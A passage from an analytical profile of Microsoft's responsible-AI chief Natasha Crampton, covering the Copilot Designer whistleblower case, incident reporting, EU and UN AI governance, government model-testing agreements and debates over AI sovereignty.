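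In response, Microsoft praised the team's "trailblazing work" and said it was increasing its overall investment in responsible AI. In her May post on the Microsoft blog, Crampton defended the closure as a structural decision but did not address the claim about speed. She added that in 2022, before the final cuts, the company had invested in the team responsible for the Azure OpenAI Service.

Her main evidence was that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI and that Microsoft would hire more, though Redmond Channel Partner noted that she gave no timetable. Microsoft reported more than 400 people by the end of 2023. This growth is reasonable evidence that the company was not abandoning the field, but it does less to address the former employee's complaint about the loss of a particular skill. More than 200 of the 350 also had other duties, and the later total did not separate such people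 from those working on responsible AI full time.

Crampton publicly defended the decision, but she wrote that "we" had made it, so her own part in it is unclear. Both explanations could be true. Executives in a hurry might prefer specialists who work inside product teams, partly because those specialists are less likely to slow a release.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time, though he did not work on the product. CNBC reported in March 2024 that he had found it producing violent and sexualised pictures, sometimes in response to ordinary requests. He began raising his concerns inside the company in December 2023, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which made the underlying model. When he published an open letter about his concerns, Microsoft's legal department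 told him to take it down.

Jones then wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. He wanted the company to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, and he asked the board for an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents.

Microsoft replied that it had strong internal channels for such concerns and encouraged employees to use them. It also said it had arranged meetings with product leaders and the Office of Responsible AI to discuss Jones's reports. So Crampton's office took part, apparently as one of the groups that heard the complaint. Within days of the CNBC report, Microsoft blocked several of the requests Jones had highlighted, but it kept the product on the market.

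That sequence suggests that publicity led to fixes within days, after three months of internal reports had not. Some fixes may already have been under way, but Microsoft did not publish a timeline that would show this.

Two months later, Microsoft published an outside test of a related product, Microsoft Designer. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tried to make it illustrate well-known false stories, and 12% of the 275 resulting images were problematic. After Microsoft improved the safeguards and ran NewsGuard's prompts again, the figure was 3.6%. Microsoft already had those prompts when it made the improvements, so the second result probably makes the product look safer than it was. The test covered misinformation, while Jones had complained mostly about violence and sex.

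In its 2025 report, Microsoft stated that every AI incident in 2024 involved malicious use and that none came from a malfunction or harmless use. This is hard to reconcile with Jones's account of ordinary requests. Perhaps his examples fell below Microsoft's threshold for an incident, or Microsoft assigned them to 2023, when he first reported them.

Microsoft has since changed how it handles such reports. By 2025 it had written response plans for 13 types of AI incident. That year its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. According to the 2026 report, Microsoft also updated its whistleblower policy and process over the previous year, partly to cover concerns about AI, to give employees more confidence in reporting them. The company does not link the update to Jones, describe the new terms, or say how many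 employees have used the process. It also does not say whether an employee who gets no answer may now take a concern outside the company.

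## Crampton's public positions on AI law, testing and sovereignty

Crampton's job also includes arguing about the rules that outsiders might impose on Microsoft, which she has done in speeches, blog posts, interviews and a book. No transcript of her testifying before a legislature has been found. Microsoft sent Brad Smith to the US Senate in 2023 and 2025, and Ginny Badanes, who runs its Tech for Society programme, to the UK Parliament in 2026. Crampton's public positions rarely differ from the company's, so it is hard to tell which she would hold in another job.

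### Stricter rules for more serious harm

In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper on how the EU might regulate AI. Crampton discussed it soon afterwards at a Microsoft centre in Brussels. According to the technology magazine Information Age, she welcomed the proposals and said that "the scope of regulation should take into account the severity of potential harm". She wanted lawmakers to focus on higher-risk uses and to move in steps because some of the questions were hard.

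Her examples came from Microsoft's Sensitive Use categories. A loan applicant could be denied a loan because a system misidentified them, and city-wide surveillance could threaten basic freedoms in a country with a poor human rights record. In effect, she was offering Microsoft's internal way of sorting cases as a model for the law.

Microsoft's *A Balancing Act* (2021), a response to the Commission's draft AI Act, gives an example of why it matters how an AI system is used. A restaurant can use the same text-analysis service to find praise in customer reviews or to shortlist job applicants from their CVs. Only the second use could seriously affect someone's rights. Microsoft therefore asked the EU to recognise the "deployer", the organisation that puts a system to use, and to assign accountability to those closest to the people affected. It added that suppliers often cannot see what their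 customers do with a service.

That arrangement would suit Microsoft, which is usually the supplier. The company accepted that suppliers should test their systems and be open about them, but the more duties depend on how a system is used, the more of them fall on customers such as the restaurant. The point about visibility is only partly convincing, because Microsoft's restrictions on facial recognition show that a supplier can learn and control a good deal when it wants to. Badanes put the principle better when she told the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights that "responsibility follows meaningful control" (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). By that test, a supplier that writes the contract and runs the servers keeps a large share of the responsibility.

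The final Act recognises deployers but also places duties on companies that make general-purpose models. Such a model can have thousands of uses, so it has no single level of severity, and a rule based only on use would not cover it.

Crampton accepted the division of duties in a January 2025 Microsoft post, *Innovating in line with the European Union’s AI Act*. She wrote that a supplier must support customers who build its tools into high-risk systems. Microsoft had sent its engineering teams a questionnaire to find any products that the Act's first bans might cover, and had changed its customer terms to forbid social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal traits). She was concerned about the details still to come in more than 60 pieces of secondary rule-making, which would settle what the Act required in practice, including how far a customer can alter a model before taking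 on the legal duties of its provider. Microsoft has a commercial interest in where that limit is set.

One of those pieces was the code of practice for general-purpose models, which Microsoft took part in developing. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. CCIA, a technology trade group, complained that it "imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers" and left signatories worse off than companies that did not sign, according to Axios' *EU lays out the rules for complying with its AI regime* (2025). Microsoft declined to comment to Axios but had signed the code by the end of July 2025, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). This is some evidence that Microsoft supported European regulation in practice as well as in speeches, although the Act would have applied to it whether or not it signed.

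The company has been less consistent in Washington. Smith (2023), in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, told a Senate subcommittee that legislation had a "critical role" in overseeing AI. In May 2025 he testified again, beside executives from OpenAI, AMD and CoreWeave. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) summarized the four as asking for minimal regulation and maximum government support. This journalist's summary covers all four witnesses and may overstate Smith's own view, but it fits poorly with Crampton's call for light rules on minor risks and firm rules on serious ones.

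### Lessons from aviation, nuclear power and climate science

In May 2024 Smith and Crampton introduced Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a book in which outside experts describe how international institutions govern other fields. Microsoft revised it that September. Smith and Crampton (2024) used the case studies to develop a framework with three layers of governance: industry standards, domestic regulation and international arrangements. They think the international layer should manage risks of global significance, make national rules compatible and spread the benefits of AI widely.

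They think this takes four functions, and they found an example of each:

- Monitoring and managing risks, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear weapons development.
- Setting standards, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for flying. Its member states do most of the enforcing at home.
- Building scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.
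- Widening access to resources, as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does for researchers.

The book discusses the limits of these comparisons fairly openly. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz, who specialise in aviation law, explained that states have strong safety and economic reasons to follow the aviation rules. A country that ignored them could find foreign airports closed to its airlines. AI has no equivalent pressure yet, and a government that hosts a leading developer may believe it gains by staying out. Trevor Findlay, an expert on nuclear governance, noted that the nuclear industry had little involvement in the atomic agency until recently. That could be read as a reason to involve AI companies earlier, as Microsoft would presumably prefer, or as proof that a regulator can work for decades with little industry involvement.

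Readers and participants in later discussions also told Microsoft that policymaking had moved ahead of the science in some areas. In response, the September edition placed more emphasis on research and on the new network of government AI safety institutes.

Crampton argued for internationally compatible rules in *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit*, a LinkedIn article she wrote after leading Microsoft's delegation to the Paris summit of February 2025. She praised the Hiroshima reporting framework, under which companies voluntarily answer the same questions about their safety work, as a step towards "streamlined expectations for reporting across borders". Compatible rules would save Microsoft money, because it sells in most of the world and could reuse its compliance work. On reporting, the company's interest largely matches the public's, since answers to the same questions are easier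 to compare.

Crampton had a more direct part in the UN's work through the 39-person advisory body on AI governance that Secretary-General António Guterres announced in October 2023. Reuters' *United Nations creates advisory body to address AI governance* (2023) named her among its members, along with executives from OpenAI and Sony. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, was one of the two co-chairs. Members from outside the industry included Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation and Nighat Dad of the Digital Rights Foundation Pakistan. The United Nations listed Crampton with her Microsoft title, but she served in a personal capacity, meaning that she did not speak for the company, though it still had an interest in the body's work.

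The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 with seven recommendations: an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building expertise, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office inside the UN. It did not recommend an agency with powers to inspect and enforce, though it left the idea open in case the risks grew. This made its proposals much closer to the climate panel than to the atomic agency. They overlap with the functions in Microsoft's book, but such ideas were already widely discussed, and no public source identifies Crampton's contribution.

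The UN has since acted on the first two. The General Assembly established the scientific panel in August 2025, and according to SpaceDaily, its first report was due in time for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Crampton had publicly supported the panel before the vote. Its members serve independently of any government, company or institution. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* quotes Guterres calling it the first "global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind.

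Independence is also the weak point in Microsoft's relations with the UN. The company has pledged several years of AI and digital infrastructure to support the UN80 reforms, while the UN is short of money. Digital Watch's *How Microsoft is shaping UN reform through digital infrastructure* treats the pledge as a sign of the UN's growing reliance on large technology companies. If the UN depends on Microsoft's systems for its daily work, it may find it harder to support rules that Microsoft dislikes. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but Smith and Crampton's case for a strong UN role would be more persuasive if Microsoft were not one of the UN's suppliers.

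### Testing that a company cannot do alone

In May 2026 Crampton announced agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), two government bodies that test advanced AI. In Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, she argued that Microsoft does many kinds of testing alone but has to work with governments on national security and large-scale threats to public safety. She wrote that the necessary expertise is "uniquely held" by the institutes and the agencies they work with.

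This is a sound argument. A company's red team can see that a model gives a detailed answer about a weapon, but it may not know whether that answer removes the obstacle that has stopped real attackers. The officials who do know are unlikely to publish it.

Both agreements cover joint testing of Microsoft's frontier models and their safeguards, but the research differs. In the US, Microsoft will work with CAISI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology on adversarial assessments, which probe a system for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse it. They plan to develop shared datasets and procedures so that other teams can repeat the tests and compare results. The work also draws on the AI Red Team's tools for detecting models that someone has tampered with. In the UK, the partners will study how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and how well safeguards contain them. They will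 also examine how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations.

Microsoft did not disclose which models the institutes will test, when, or how much access they will have. It promised to "share what we learn" but did not otherwise commit to publishing the results. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes the arrangement as pre-deployment testing, but Microsoft's announcement does not use that term. The difference matters because a warning after release can lead to repairs but can no longer delay the product.

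The agreements are voluntary, and they give Microsoft access to expertise it could not hire and let it tell customers that government specialists have examined its models. Google and xAI signed up too, so refusing would have been conspicuous. The institutes also benefit. According to ITPro, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said such agreements help CAISI scale up its work "at a critical moment". Voluntary arrangements can also start long before a legislature agrees on a law.

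The agreements leave open who acts on a bad result. In an earlier interview, Crampton said her team was focused on keeping people in the decision-making loop so they could step in if a system behaved in unintended ways. GZERO Media's *Scared of rogue AI?* responded by asking "whose hands are on the switch". Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, the company's own executives decide whether to release its most advanced models. Crampton's argument seems to call for more than the agreements provide. If a company cannot judge these dangers alone, it is odd to let it alone decide whether anyone else may judge them. She did not draw that conclusion in the announcement.

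Crampton also supports shared tests that anyone can examine. Microsoft contributes to MLCommons, a non-profit whose AILuminate benchmarks measure the safety and security of AI systems, and is working with institutions in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to extend them beyond English. The pilot has 7,000 prompts that combine text and images, in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean. In *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, Smith and Crampton explained that machine translation is a poor substitute because local expressions change meaning when translated. The partners are therefore building the tests from local material, which should find failures that an English test would miss. But Microsoft is co-leading work on a test that its own products may have to pass, and the result will deserve more trust if the other partners have a real say in the questions.

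### Sovereignty without isolation

Many governments now want "AI sovereignty", but they define it differently. Crampton gave her definition in an interview at the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva, quoted in the headline of Euronews' *‘AI sovereignty doesn’t mean doing it alone,’ says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief* (2026). Allen (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Sovereignty Model Could Shape the Future of Government AI*, summarised her view as control without isolation. On this view, a country should use the best technology available anywhere, adapt it to its own laws, languages and values, and keep control of how people deploy it.

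Allen, a technology analyst, also called this "a clever position for Microsoft to take", because it lets governments choose Microsoft without feeling that they have given up sovereignty. Microsoft already offers them extra controls in its public cloud, private systems for customers who want more separation, and partnerships with national firms. Ongena (2026), in *Sovereign AI*, promoted a joint offering with Nvidia, the chipmaker, less than three months after the Geneva interview.

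Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, made nearly the opposite case in Vienna on 14 September 2026. According to Stan (2026) in *Lagarde*, she warned that AI will soon screen goods at borders, watch patients on hospital wards and clear bank payments. If a foreign power then withdrew access or changed the terms, she said, every sector would be affected at once. She called this power "leverage of a kind no trade partner has ever held over Europe". She noted that the US hosts three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe 5%, and concluded that Europe must produce its own AI.

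Crampton and Lagarde are largely talking about different kinds of control. Crampton means control over use (where the data is stored, which rules apply and what the system may do), while Lagarde means control over supply, which none of those settings can guarantee. A government could have every sovereign option Microsoft sells and still lose the service because of a decision in Washington.

That has already happened to users of another company's models. Caribou's *The off switch problem* describes a US export-control directive that suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models for all foreign nationals. Teams working on fraud detection and public helplines were building with the models on a Friday and could not log in the next day. Siya Madyibi, who heads Microsoft's legal and corporate affairs in South Africa, told a company event in Cape Town that US sanctions on the country would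 directly affect customers' data, ITWeb reported. Madyibi said the risk might seem unlikely but that nobody could dismiss it entirely.

Private systems on local hardware would probably withstand such an order better than a public cloud, but they do not remove the dependence. Data & Society's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty in and from the Majority World* gives the example of a state that owns its data centre but needs a foreign firm for updates. It argues that sovereignty "risks becoming symbolic" if a state lacks the power to shape such dependencies or leave them. That power is a more useful test than who owns the building, and a government could apply the test to Microsoft by asking how long its own services would keep running without the company and what it would cost to move them elsewhere.

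Full independence would be very expensive, however, and Lagarde's own figures support Crampton's argument. Lagarde put Europe's shortfall in data centres over the next ten years at up to €600 billion. The US produced 59 notable AI models last year, while France and the UK produced one each. Europe will therefore rely on foreign suppliers for years even if it follows Lagarde's advice, so it has good reason to secure better terms in the meantime. Poorer countries have even fewer alternatives. In their February 2026 post, Smith and Crampton wrote that it was "difficult to imagine" the Global South meeting its needs for data centres, connectivity and electricity without foreign investment.

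The other half of Crampton's case concerns unequal access to AI. She said in Geneva that the digital divide must not become an even greater AI divide. Il Sole 24 Ore reported Microsoft data that put generative AI use at 25% in the Global North and 14% in the Global South. These figures measure how many people use the technology, not how much they benefit from it, and they come from a company that profits when more people use it.

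In response, Microsoft plans to invest $50 billion in the Global South by the end of the decade. Smith and Crampton gave no starting year, so the annual amount is unclear, but they said more than $8 billion went into data centres serving these regions in the last fiscal year. Business Report (2026), a South African newspaper, compared the plan with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent on data centres in a single year, more than half of it in the US. If the two yearly figures cover the same period, the Global South, where most of the world's people live, received about a tenth of the spending.

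Some of the cheaper work may matter more to people who do not speak English. Microsoft's researchers have built speech recognition for six Kenyan languages that runs on mobile devices. The company also runs LINGUA Africa, a $5.5 million programme for language data and models, with the Masakhane African Languages Hub and the Gates Foundation. Business Report approved of the idea but found the sum modest for the number of languages involved.
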